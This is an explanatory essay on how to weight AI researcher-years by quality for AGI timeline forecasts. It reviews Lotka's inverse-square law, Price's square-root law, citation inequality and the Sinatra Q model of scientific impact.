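# Unequal scientific productivity and the quality-weighting of AI researcher-years

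## Researcher-years, quality weights and why forecasters count them

A small share of scientists produces a large share of papers, citations and breakthroughs. Anyone measuring how much research a field has done therefore has to choose whether to count every researcher equally or give more productive researchers more weight. Economists face this choice when they study how research turns into technology. So do some forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. These forecasters treat the amount of AI research done so far as evidence about how much more is needed to reach AGI.

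A field that has grown from 10 people to 10,000 over some decades has increased its yearly effort a thousandfold only if its members now contribute as much, on average, as the first 10 did. If the founders were unusually able and most later arrivals do routine work, effort may have grown only a hundredfold. If the field now attracts stronger people than it did at the start, effort has grown more than a thousandfold.

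### Counting people, years and talent

Headcount is the number of researchers, with each person counting as one. A researcher-year is one year of work by one researcher, and cumulative effort is the sum of all the researcher-years since the field began.

Headcount exceeds researcher-years because few researchers do research all year. *The elephant in the room* (2016), a comment on how universities measure research productivity, argues that even an exact count of a university's researchers in one field is not detailed enough, since teaching and other duties take up part of their time. Ten professors who each teach for half the year supply five researcher-years. It is also unclear where a field ends. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of computer chess, where one could count the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world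 who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base.

When a field grows at a steady rate, most of its cumulative effort is recent. Suppose a field grows from 10 people to 10,000 over 64 years, or about 11% a year. It accumulates roughly 93,000 researcher-years, of which the first decade supplies about 180 and the last six and a half years supply half. A forecaster who counts heads therefore treats the founding decade as 0.2% of all the field's work, which will seem too low to anyone who thinks highly of the founders' work.

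A quality weight is a number by which one multiplies a researcher-year to reflect how much it contributes, and quality-weighted effort is the sum of researcher-years after this multiplication. Suppose that in the original group of ten, one person writes nine papers a year and the other nine people write one each. The group writes eighteen papers, and one person accounts for half. If papers are the measure, the prolific researcher gets a weight of 9, the others get a weight of 1, and ten researcher-years become 18 units of weighted effort. What happens to growth then depends on the mix of people at the start and at the end:

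| Field of 10 | Field of 10,000 | Weighted effort per year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prolific, 9 ordinary | 1,000 prolific, 9,000 ordinary | 18 to 18,000 | 1,000-fold |
| 1 prolific, 9 ordinary | 1 prolific, 9,999 ordinary | 18 to 10,008 | 556-fold |
| 10 prolific | 10 prolific, 9,990 ordinary | 90 to 10,080 | 112-fold |

When the mix of researchers stays the same, the quality weights cancel out and headcount gives the right growth rate, however unequal the researchers are. Headcount misstates growth only if average quality changes over time, which cannot be shown just by finding that a tenth of researchers write half the papers. With weights of 1 and 9, average quality can fall by at most a factor of nine, so even the most extreme change of mix reduces a thousandfold increase to about 111-fold. Over 64 years, that lowers annual growth from about 11% to a little under 8%. Larger corrections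 would need larger weights. Even with a weight of 9, the founders' first decade accounts for less than 2% of cumulative effort.

How large the weights can get depends on how heavy-tailed the distribution of output is, meaning how much of the total comes from very large values. Several formulas describe heavy-tailed distributions, and real data often isn't enough to choose between them. So in its review *How much do people differ in productivity?*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends a simpler measure, the share of all output that comes from the top 10% or the top 1%. In many regular jobs, according to the review, the top 10% account for about a quarter of output and the top 1% for 3 or 4%. At the other extreme, about 1% of the founders of startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator hold 80% of the equity. The ten-person field, where the top 10% produce half of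 the output, lies between the two.

Because the distribution of researcher quality has a heavy tail, the average quality of ten researchers depends a great deal on whether one of them is extraordinary, while the average of 10,000 is fairly stable. Forecasters therefore can't infer a small group's quality from researchers in general and have to assess its members.

### Output, influence and what would be lost

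So far "quality" has meant papers written. The word can mean at least two other things, and the weights come out differently for each.

Output is the easiest to count, but measuring it already involves a choice between quantity and merit. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) examines whether the scientists who publish most also do the best work, or whether volume comes at the expense of quality. If it does, weights based on paper counts exaggerate the contribution of prolific authors. Pay can also serve as a proxy for expected output. *National research assessment exercises* (2018), a study of Italian universities in the hard sciences, measures research labour first by the number of researchers and then by their relative cost. The second measure uses university salaries as quality weights, so a higher-paid professor counts for more than a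 lower-paid one.

Influence is the extent to which other people's work builds on a researcher's own, and citations are the usual measure. Someone who writes a single paper that the whole field uses has low output and high influence. But citations attract more citations. 80,000 Hours notes that they could have a heavy tail even if scientific ability did not, for instance if everyone cites whichever paper already has the most. The same ambiguity arises outside science. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, examined the victories of German fighter pilots in the Second World War, the research grants of American biology and computer science faculty, and the medals of Olympic swimmers and fencers. They note that heavy-tailed success is common in human competition, but that it is unclear when it reflects runaway dominance and when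 it reflects a fair chance for skill to accumulate.

A researcher's marginal contribution is what the field would lose without them. It can be far smaller than their output, because somebody else may be about to make the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton studied such cases, which he called multiples. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cites a list of some 150 independent duplicate discoveries and inventions that two other sociologists had compiled by 1922. He took them to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Taken to its extreme, this argument gives great scientists no special weight. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, quotes the summary printed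 above a 1961 magazine article by Merton. The summary describes an argument that makes the individual genius "superfluous to a sociological concept of scientific progress", but it credits Merton with a broader view.

The limiting argument goes too far, at least for anyone interested in dates. If rivals would have made a discovery two years later, the person who made it first brought it forward by two years. That difference matters to a forecaster asking when AGI will arrive, even though a historian asking whether the discovery would ever have happened can ignore it.

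Suppose that, in the ten-person field, rivals elsewhere were close behind the prolific researcher on seven of the nine papers. The researcher's output weight is still 9, but their marginal contribution is nearer to 2. Suppose also that one of the researchers who publish one paper a year wrote the software on which the other nine researchers depend. That person's output weight is 1, but the field might lose more without them than without anyone else, in which case ranking these two people by marginal contribution would reverse their ranking by output. Whether citations reflect the software's importance depends on whether colleagues cite the tools they use.

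Economists also use "marginal researcher" to mean the next person a field would hire. Some divide research spending by wages to count "effective researchers". Erdil and colleagues relay a warning that this adjustment may not be enough, because the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one. If a field hires its best candidates first, its thousandth researcher adds less than its tenth even when nobody's abilities have changed.

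Luck makes quality weights harder to set. A lottery has extremely unequal outcomes, as 80,000 Hours points out, even though every ticket had the same chance beforehand. If breakthroughs worked like that, one researcher in a thousand might make all of them, and headcount would still be the correct measure of effort because every researcher would have had the same chance. Weights for a forecast should therefore probably reflect the contribution expected in advance from a researcher-year, beyond what others would have done anyway. That is the hardest of these quantities to observe, and most of the available data concern output and influence after the fact.

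### Why forecasters count effort at all

Even someone who knows nothing about how AI works can learn from the fact that people have tried and failed to build AGI. How much they can learn depends on the effort spent. Failure after ten researcher-years is hardly informative, whereas failure after a hundred thousand shows that a few hundred would not have been enough and should raise estimates of the problem's difficulty. The total also gives a scale for future work. A field that is about to do as much work in the next seven years as in its whole history will soon make, in a sense, a second full attempt. A long record of failure suggests that AGI is further off and fast growth suggests that it is nearer, so forecasters need a measure of effort to weigh the two.

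Tom Davidson made this reasoning precise in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson asks what someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop and usually taken as the start of AI research, should believe about when AGI will arrive. Once a year, this person receives figures for the field's inputs, such as researcher-years and computation, and learns that nobody has built AGI yet, but hears nothing about what AI systems can do. In the shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson describes the result as an outside view, a starting point that one should then adjust using more specific evidence. Many current forecasts start from that specific evidence instead. For example, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, relies partly on how much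 AI already speeds up programming.

In Davidson's preferred version of the model for researcher-years, every 1% increase in the cumulative total has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Since only percentage changes matter, weighting every researcher-year in history by 9 would change nothing, as in the first row of the table. The model also needs a growth rate. Davidson wants the average growth in the number of AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality", but he reports that none of the data sources he reviewed gives it directly.

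Davidson's stand-ins for the number of AI researchers do not agree very well. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. One source counted 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, which implies growth of 13% a year if there were 10 researchers in 1956. A 2017 study by the Chinese company Tencent put the number of researchers at 200,000, which implies 17%. Rates across all his sources ranged from 3% to 21%. Davidson chose the AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field, whose 2019 edition showed the number of peer-reviewed AI papers growing by 11.4% a year over two decades.

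Using 11.4% is reasonable, but it is the growth rate of papers. It equals the growth of headcount only if the number of papers per researcher stayed constant, and it equals the growth of quality-weighted effort only if the average paper also stayed equally valuable. Neither assumption is obviously true. Weighted effort has grown more slowly than 11.4% if the average paper has become less valuable, and faster if researchers now get more done per paper.

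### What could settle the weights

Forecasters have to base their weights on evidence less direct than a field's record of progress. In principle, they could try several measures of research input, some weighted and some not, and keep the one that best explains that progress. Erdil and colleagues considered this approach for research in general and were pessimistic. They write that, in practice, often no measure of input explains progress significantly better than the assumption that input has no effect.

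Paper counts can show how unequal output is and whether the most prolific authors' share changes as a field expands, but not whether the papers mattered. Citation studies come closer to measuring that, and studies that follow the same scientists through their careers can help separate lasting ability from luck. The best evidence on marginal contribution comes from natural experiments in which a leading scientist dies, emigrates or arrives for reasons unrelated to the state of the field, and researchers can observe what happens to everyone else. Studies of teams help assess whether individual weights still make sense once a single project needs hundreds of people.

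Employers set much of a researcher's pay before they know the results, so pay reflects their expectations and not just a lucky outcome, although it also reflects scarcity and bargaining power. The average quality of AI researchers may have risen or fallen since 1956, and economic theory gives reasons to expect either. Counts of elite AI researchers can show whether their number has grown as fast as the field, and the historical record of the founding decades can show how unusual the first small group was. For the most recent years, when much of the important work happens inside companies, the judgement of people who work there may be the only evidence on how much a few individuals matter and how far AI agents can replace the rest.

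Even good evidence on all these points might make little difference to a forecast. To find out, a forecaster would have to calculate how much the probability of AGI changes when one set of plausible weights replaces another.

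## Paper counts, Lotka's law and Price's square-root law

The statistician Alfred Lotka wanted to know how much people of different calibre contribute to scientific progress, and he began with a simple count of publications. For *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Lotka, 1926), he tallied the entries under each name beginning with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all current work in chemistry. This gave him 6,891 chemists. He also tallied entries for 1,325 physicists in Felix Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik*, a book of tables listing outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900. He valued this second source because it took some account of quality as well as volume.

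In both lists, nearly three in five people had a single entry, and far fewer had two or three. Lotka described the decline with a formula:

f(n) = C / nᵃ

Here f(n) is the share of authors with exactly n papers, the exponent a sets how fast that share falls as n grows, and the constant C makes the shares add up to 1. The best-fitting exponents were 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. Both are close to 2, and an exponent of exactly 2 gives Lotka's inverse-square law. Under that law, for every 100 authors with one paper there should be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, C must be 6/π², or 0.608, so about 61% of authors should have just one paper.

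| Papers | Chemists | Physicists | Inverse-square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Lotka printed his counts in full, so we can calculate how concentrated output was. The top 10% of the chemists wrote 53% of the papers and the top 1% wrote 16%. The figures for the physicists are 44% and 11%. Output was much more unequal in both groups than in the regular jobs in the 80,000 Hours review.

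These shares translate directly into weights. Chemists in the top tenth averaged 17.6 papers over the decade and everyone else averaged 1.7, a ratio of about ten to one. This is close to the weights of 9 and 1 in the earlier example of a ten-person field. The top 1% averaged 55 papers, about 16 times the overall mean of 3.3. Larger weights apply only to a handful of people, such as the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, who had 346 entries.

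### The authors Lotka left out

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, Lotka's formula becomes a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. Lotka fitted this line by least squares, using only the first 30 points for the chemists and the first 17 for the physicists. Beyond those points, so few people had written each number of papers that the counts fluctuated.

This left out 71 chemists and 16 physicists, about 1% of the authors, but Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, calculated that the cut removed 17% of the chemistry papers and 13% of the physics entries. They also point out that statisticians now consider a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes an unreliable way to identify a power law such as Lotka's. The omission is a problem for anyone who wants to weight researchers by quality, because the exponent describes the many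 people with a few papers, not the prolific ones on whom the size of the largest weights depends.

Lotka's table suggests that his inverse-square law predicts too many extremely productive chemists, at least above 60 papers. The law predicts that about 69 of the 6,891 chemists should have more than 60 papers, but the table has 14. Lotka, however, remarked in a footnote that there were somewhat more extremely productive people than the law would predict.

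Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the full chemistry data with a formula that allows for this shortfall. It multiplies a power law with an exponent of 1.815 by e^(−0.0173n), a factor that halves with every 40 additional papers. This factor hardly matters for someone with three papers, but it cuts the predicted number of authors with 100 papers by more than four fifths. The formula fits significantly better than a pure power law, with a test statistic of 117.8 against a threshold of 6.64. The largest gap between the predicted and actual cumulative shares fell from 1.7 to 0.8 percentage points. Smolinsky cautions that with nearly 7,000 authors even small differences look significant, but one would still expect some kind of cutoff because working hours are limited.

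Outside chemistry and physics, tests of the exponent of 2 have had mixed results. Two researchers in the 1970s reported that the law held for authors in a history-of-technology journal and for writers on map librarianship. Coile (1978), in *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, redid both tests, counting only senior authors as Lotka had, and found that the law fit neither dataset. In the history-of-technology journal, 76% of authors had written one article, compared with the 61% the law predicts. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021), a study of publications on artificial intelligence, reviews other tests. One found that library science needed an exponent of 4, which would mean that 92% of authors write only one paper. Another found that computer science follows the inverse-square law if the data come from a large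 collection of journals.

Some of this variety may come from differences in method. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, judged tests of the law mostly incomparable and inconclusive because researchers had analysed the data so differently. It seems safest to treat the exponent of 2 as a rule of thumb for authors with up to about 30 papers.

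### Skills that multiply

Research output is much more unequal than most human abilities. William Shockley offered an explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957), after finding that some people in research laboratories published at least fifty times as fast as others. He proposed that a paper requires success at a series of separate tasks, and that a person's output is proportional to the product of their abilities at each.

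Stanford's *How to publish* lists Shockley's eight tasks. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist in improving it during editing. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at every task will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much, and someone who is 63% better will produce about fifty times as much.

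The model also predicts the shape of the distribution. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, and a sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve. The logarithm of output should therefore follow a bell curve, which means that output follows a lognormal distribution. Like power laws, lognormal distributions have a long upper tail, and the two can be hard to tell apart over a limited range. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on such multi-step processes by the writer Gwern Branwen, complains that people who fit power laws don't always check whether a lognormal would fit better.

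Recent data from Brazil favour the lognormal. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, collected the publication records of 26,876 holders of a prestigious research fellowship, who had written 2.4 million articles. A lognormal described the number of papers per person much better than a power law did, and better than every other distribution they tried. They also drew 10,000 artificial samples from the fitted lognormal. Nearly half of these lay further from the curve than the real data did, so the data are consistent with a lognormal.

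The fitted curve implies that the top 10% of these researchers wrote about 30% of the papers and the top 1% about 6%. On this estimate, the top tenth were about four times as productive as the rest, compared with ten times among Lotka's chemists. If this inequality came from eight independent and equally variable abilities, a person one standard deviation above average in one of them would be only about 30% better at it.

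Much of the difference from Lotka probably comes from who is in the sample. All the Brazilians had won a competitive fellowship, published at least ten papers and kept publishing for ten years or more. Lotka's list included everyone who had published once and then stopped. A forecaster therefore has to choose weights that suit the group being counted. Weights of ten to one might suit a count of everyone who has ever authored an AI paper, but they would probably exaggerate the differences among established researchers.

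### Success that breeds success

In Shockley's model, productive people are better at research to begin with. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) that very unequal output can also arise among people who start out exactly alike. He assumed only that each success makes the next more likely, a process called cumulative advantage. An author who has published is more likely to publish again, perhaps because a paper brings a job, money or students.

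Price illustrated the process with urns. In the version that best matches authors, everyone who has written a first paper gets an urn with one red ball and two black ones, and draws a ball. A black ball ends the author's career. After a red ball, the author writes another paper, puts the ball back, adds an extra red one and draws again. The chance of continuing is 1/3 after the first paper, 1/2 after the second and 3/5 after the third, and it keeps rising towards 1.

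By these rules, 67% of authors write one paper, 17% write two and 7% write three. Among Lotka's chemists, the figures were 58%, 15% and 7%. The urn model also fits the top end well. For 6,891 authors, it predicts that the most productive will have about 117 papers. Abderhalden had three times as many, but the runner-up in Lotka's table had 114.

A model with no differences in talent reproduces Lotka's data rather well, and one built on such differences predicts the lognormal found in Brazil. We can't tell from the shape of the curve which model is right, especially since cumulative advantage can also produce a lognormal. Lotka warned in 1926 that "the mere form of such a distribution throws little or no light" on what lies behind it.

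Changes over a career offer a better test. If advantage accumulates, researchers who start out with similar output should differ more as their careers progress. Frota and colleagues grouped the Brazilian fellows by years since their PhD and calculated a Gini index for each group, which runs from 0 when everyone publishes equally to 1 when one person writes everything. The index was around 0.4 overall and rose steadily, by 0.019 per decade of career age.

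Cumulative advantage predicts this pattern, but the increase is small, perhaps partly because the fellowship had already selected people with similar records. The comparison is also between different people at different ages. Inequality was already considerable among those with the shortest careers, and differences in ability or early luck could explain much of it. Cumulative advantage and these early differences probably both contribute, but paper counts alone are not enough to determine how much each matters.

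### Deriving Price's square-root law

In a 1963 book, Price proposed that in a field with N authors, √N of them write half the papers. That would be 10 people in a field of 100 and 100 people in a field of 10,000. If this held as fields grow, the group writing half the papers would grow much more slowly than the total number of authors.

Price's law follows from the inverse-square law. Suppose a field has N authors and N/n of them have written at least n papers. The number with exactly n papers is then N/n − N/(n+1), or N/(n(n+1)), which is close to an inverse square when n is large.

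If authors are ranked from most to least productive, the author at rank r has about N/r papers, because r people have written at least that many. The most productive author has about N papers, the second has N/2 and the third N/3. Together, the top r authors have written N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/r) papers, which is roughly N × ln r, where ln is the natural logarithm. All N authors have written roughly N × ln N, so the top r authors' share is ln r / ln N. Since ln √N is half of ln N, the top √N authors have written half the papers, and each of them has written at least √N papers.

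The result depends on a delicate balance. With an exponent of exactly 2, the authors with 10 to 100 papers write about as much in total as those with 100 to 1,000, because each tenfold increase in papers per person comes with a tenfold fall in the number of people. If the exponent is a little higher, the less productive groups dominate. If it is lower, the stars do. Repeating the calculation for an idealised field of 10,000 authors shows how quickly the share of the top 100 changes:

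| Exponent | Share of papers by the top 100 of 10,000 authors |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 66% |
| 2.0 | 53% |
| 2.1 | 42% |
| 2.7 | 14% |
| 3.0 | 9% |

(The share at 2.0 is slightly above half because the logarithms are approximations.) For any exponent above 2, the share of the top √N also shrinks as the field grows.

The derivation requires the balance to hold up to the most prolific author, which is unrealistic for real scientists. In a field of 10,000 authors, one person would have to write 10,000 papers.

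### Testing Price's law

A common illustration of Lotka's law has 100 authors with one paper, 25 with two, 11 with three, and so on down to one author with ten, for a total of 155 authors and 294 papers. The square root of 155 is about 12. The top 12 authors wrote 82 papers, or 28% of the total, and it takes the top 32 to reach half.

The example falls short because it stops at ten papers per author. Extending the series to 100 adds only eight or nine authors, but they write about 226 papers. The top 13 of 164 authors then account for 51% of the output, about the half that Price's law predicts. The inverse-square law and the square-root law are therefore compatible in theory, as long as nothing limits the output of the most productive authors.

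Output in both of Lotka's datasets is much less concentrated than Price's law predicts. Under that law, the square root of the number of authors should account for half the papers. The square root of 6,891 is 83, and the top 83 chemists wrote 18% of the papers. The top 36 of the 1,325 physicists account for 22% of the entries. Half the output came from about 600 chemists, or 9% of them, and about 180 physicists, or 14%. Popular summaries of Price's law often claim the opposite, that real output is even more concentrated than Price predicted.

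Price acknowledged in his 1976 paper that, in Lotka's data and many other examples, the number of authors at high paper counts falls off faster than the square-root law requires. He preferred an exponent of about 2.7, which implies that the most prolific of a million authors would have about 3,400 papers, close to the record of 3,904 that he credits to the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell. But with that exponent, the top 100 of 10,000 authors write only about 14% of the papers, as the table shows.

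Later researchers also found problems with Price's law. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, derived the probability distribution that satisfies the law exactly and found no empirical support for that distribution as a model of publication. Egghe (1987), in *An exact calculation of Price's law for the law of Lotka*, proved that the share of the top authors depends on the average number of papers per author, so the square-root law can't hold in every field.

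Nicholls (1988), in *Price's square root law*, tested the law empirically and also found no support for it. The mathematician Ronald Rousseau, in a mailing-list message titled *Price and Rousseau* (2002), cites that study as one of two that had shown the law to be "too simple". The other was a 1976 paper that Price himself co-wrote. Forecasters therefore have very little evidence for assuming that half of all AI research comes from the square root of the number of AI researchers.

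### What paper counts cannot show

Paper counts give a breakthrough and a routine measurement the same credit. Auerbach's tables partly correct for this because they list only contributions that a historian of physics thought important. The top tenth of the physicists account for a smaller share of the entries in the tables than the top tenth of the chemists do of the papers in the chemistry index. This is weak evidence against the idea that important work is more concentrated than total output, because the tables cover all of history and the index covers ten years. The tables also come from a 110-page book, which has little room for any one physicist's lesser contributions.

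Joint papers are a harder problem than they were in Lotka's day. Lotka gave all the credit to the senior author, and he noted that Abderhalden had help with his 346 contributions. Fifty years later, Price admitted that there was still no adequate theory of how to divide credit. According to *The Science of Collaboration*, nearly half of science and engineering papers had a single author in 1955, but by 2000 teams wrote 80% of all papers.

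The choice of counting rule can greatly change measured productivity. If ten people write one paper each and put all ten names on every paper, the group still produces ten papers, but a count that gives each author full credit makes each person appear ten times as productive. Full counting also favours prolific researchers. In the Brazilian data, a researcher with 1% more papers had about 1.3% more co-authors on average, so people with longer publication lists also tended to have more help from others.

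Author lists also omit everyone who publishes nothing. Zener (1968) describes a typical distribution from Shockley's data on large laboratories, in which more than a third of the professional staff published no papers in four years. If a third of chemists had also been missing from Lotka's list, half the papers would have come from about 6% of all chemists instead of 9%. Some of the laboratory staff who published nothing may have been building instruments or running the laboratory, work that would add nothing to a count of papers.

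A quality weight multiplies a researcher-year, but most of these studies count papers over ten years or a whole career. Price cites an earlier study he did with a colleague, in which authors differed less in how fast they published than in how many years they stayed active. Someone who publishes two papers a year for 30 years has 60 times the output of someone who publishes one paper and leaves after six months, but their output per researcher-year is the same. Where career length is the reason for unequal output, an accurate count of researcher-years already captures most of the inequality, and adding weights based on total papers would count it twice.

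Even a difference in yearly output may come more from the position than from the person. A professor who publishes ten times as much as a colleague may have ten times the ability, or may have been lucky early on and now run a large laboratory. If the cause is ability, the field loses most of that output when the professor leaves, but if it is the laboratory, a successor could take over the students and equipment and publish nearly as much.

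## Citation and career studies of impact and luck

Citations can roughly distinguish a breakthrough from a routine measurement, and they are distributed even more unequally than papers. Studies that follow scientists through their careers suggest that much of this inequality comes from luck with individual papers, and that lasting differences between scientists are a good deal smaller than the differences in their citation totals.

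### How concentrated citations are

In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) counted the scientists who published every year from 1996 to 2011. Of the 15.15 million authors listed for that period in Scopus, a database of scientific literature, only 150,608, about 1%, did so. This core appeared on 41.7% of all papers and on 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

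Those shares exaggerate the core's contribution, because a paper counts towards them if even one of its authors belongs to the core. If every author instead gets credit for every paper they signed, the core has about 20% of authorships and 31% of citations, calculated from the study's averages. Core members had 44 times as many citations as other authors on average, mostly because they had written 25 times as many papers. They had only 1.8 times as many citations per paper. Part of the gap in paper numbers comes from how many years people published, since 58% of authors in the database published in just one of the 16 years. A count of researcher-years already allows for this.

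Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, followed 4 million authors and found that the most-cited 1% increased their share of citations from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. Those shares imply that the average author in the top 1% had 16 times as many citations as the average author outside it in 2000, and 26 times as many in 2015.

Co-authorship explains some of this rise. Over the period, the top 1% put their names on more joint papers, while ordinary scientists joined larger teams but published slightly less. But the top 1% also increased their share when Nielsen and Andersen divided each paper's citations equally among its authors, so giving every author full credit can't be the whole explanation. Dividing the credit is only a partial correction, because someone who signs 20 papers, each with four colleagues, still gets as much credit as someone who writes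 four papers alone. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the two researchers suggests that huge teams, interdisciplinary work and better computation could all play a role, but says more research is needed to establish the link.

Computer science may be an exception to the trend. Citation inequality appears to have fallen by 7% in computer and information sciences while it rose by 29% in clinical medicine. But the computer science figure is based on only about 15,000 papers, compared with 9.6 million for clinical medicine.

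Recent studies also find steep inequality. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, used Google Scholar data on leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge. About 10% of a university's scientists generated 65% of its citations, or about 17 times as many per scientist as the rest, while half generated only 3%. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists over 30 years and found that the most productive tenth stood out mainly by publishing in the most prestigious journals. Part of that result probably follows from their productivity measure, which gives more credit for papers in prestigious journals. They also cite their earlier finding that the top tenth consistently produced about half of Polish papers over three decades.

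It seems reasonable to apply such figures to a field that nobody has studied as closely. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity*, compared 9.6 million researchers across 30 fields and found that typical numbers of papers and citations differed widely between fields, but the shape of the distribution was much the same in all of them. Like shares of papers, these figures only help to set the size of the weights and can't show whether average quality has changed.

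### The random-impact rule and the Q model

Citations are also very unequal among papers by the same person. Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Normalized fractional Hirsch Index and Modified Pareto Law*, found that about 14% of a Nobel laureate's papers typically receive about 86% of the laureate's citations. Biswas, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Does Excellence Correspond to Universal Inequality Level?*, examined 126,067 researchers with at least 100 papers. Most commonly, a researcher's most-cited paper had about 20 times as many citations as their average paper. A fixed level of talent can't explain such differences within one career.

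In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate talent from luck. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no gap longer than five years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years.

"Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact" (Sinatra et al., 2016) found that a physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers, a pattern it called the random-impact rule. In a career of 50 papers, the first, the 25th and the last each have a 2% chance of being the most cited. Scientists tend to publish their best-known work fairly early because they write more papers in those years.

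If luck were all that mattered, physicists with equally many papers would differ only by chance. In fact, some of them produced highly cited papers again and again. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each scientist a personal factor, Q, and modelled the citations of a paper as

c = Q × p

Here p is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from a distribution that is the same for all scientists. Q stays constant throughout a career. p and Q both follow lognormal distributions, as does the number of papers each scientist writes.

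The review *Author Impact* (2020) sets out a formula for estimating a scientist's Q, which averages the logarithms of their papers' citations, subtracts the average logarithm of luck and converts the result back from logarithms. Suppose a physicist has three papers with 5, 10 and 20 citations. Their geometric mean is 10, and dividing by a typical luck factor of 2.5 gives a Q of 4. The median physicist in the sample had a Q of about 2.5, so with equal luck this physicist's papers would get about 1.6 times as many citations as the median physicist's.

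Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd worked out how unequal each part of the model is. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, the full review behind the 80,000 Hours summary, give these shares:

| Quantity in the fitted model | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, across papers | 38% | 8.7% |
| Papers per scientist | 24% | 4.0% |
| Q, across scientists | 21% | 3.1% |
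| Total citations per scientist | 34% | 7.2% |

Luck is the most unequal factor. On a logarithmic scale, the shares in the table imply a variance of about 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation in the citations of a single paper. But the variance of average luck over n papers is only 0.93/n, so after 28 papers, the median for these physicists, Q accounts for about 86% of the variation in their typical citations per paper.

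This is a good argument for weighting people rather than papers, because how someone's papers usually do mostly reflects Q, while the success of one famous paper mostly reflects luck. It also means the weights should be modest. The top tenth of physicists by Q have 2.4 times the average Q of the rest, while the top tenth by total citations have 4.6 times as many citations as the rest.

Daniel and Todd conclude that total citations differ mainly because of Q. That seems wrong, because the total depends on Q multiplied by the number of papers, and the number of papers varies more in their table. Writing many papers contributes at least as much to a high total as writing better ones.

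### Whether Q measures ability

Q is whatever stays constant about a scientist's citations. That could be talent, but a lifelong post at a famous university would have the same effect, and Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the model works equally well if Q reflects education or institution.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, went further and simulated 1,000 scientists of equal ability who wrote 25 papers each. They mostly copied their citations from recent papers, and were more likely to copy a citation if the cited author was already well known. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations ignored the author's reputation, the chance would be about 0.2%. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated what a model without Q would predict, and correcting this greatly reduces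 the Q model's advantage in his simulated data.

Prizes give mixed evidence on whether citations reflect merit. Sinatra and colleagues report that Q predicts who will win them. But Simkin found only 6 of the 22 winners (27%) of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was missing. Still, under 1% of all mathematicians were on the list, so citations can't be wholly unrelated to merit.

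Better evidence for ability comes from a measurement made before anyone has a reputation that could affect it. Daniel and Todd cite a study of contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later in life, so ten more points would predict about 55% more citations. Some of this association could come from the universities that admit high scorers.

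*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the Q model also fits creative work outside science. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested the model on software in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measuring how many other software packages came to depend on each programmer's work. The timing of the biggest hit was again close to random, though it was slightly more likely to come early in a career.

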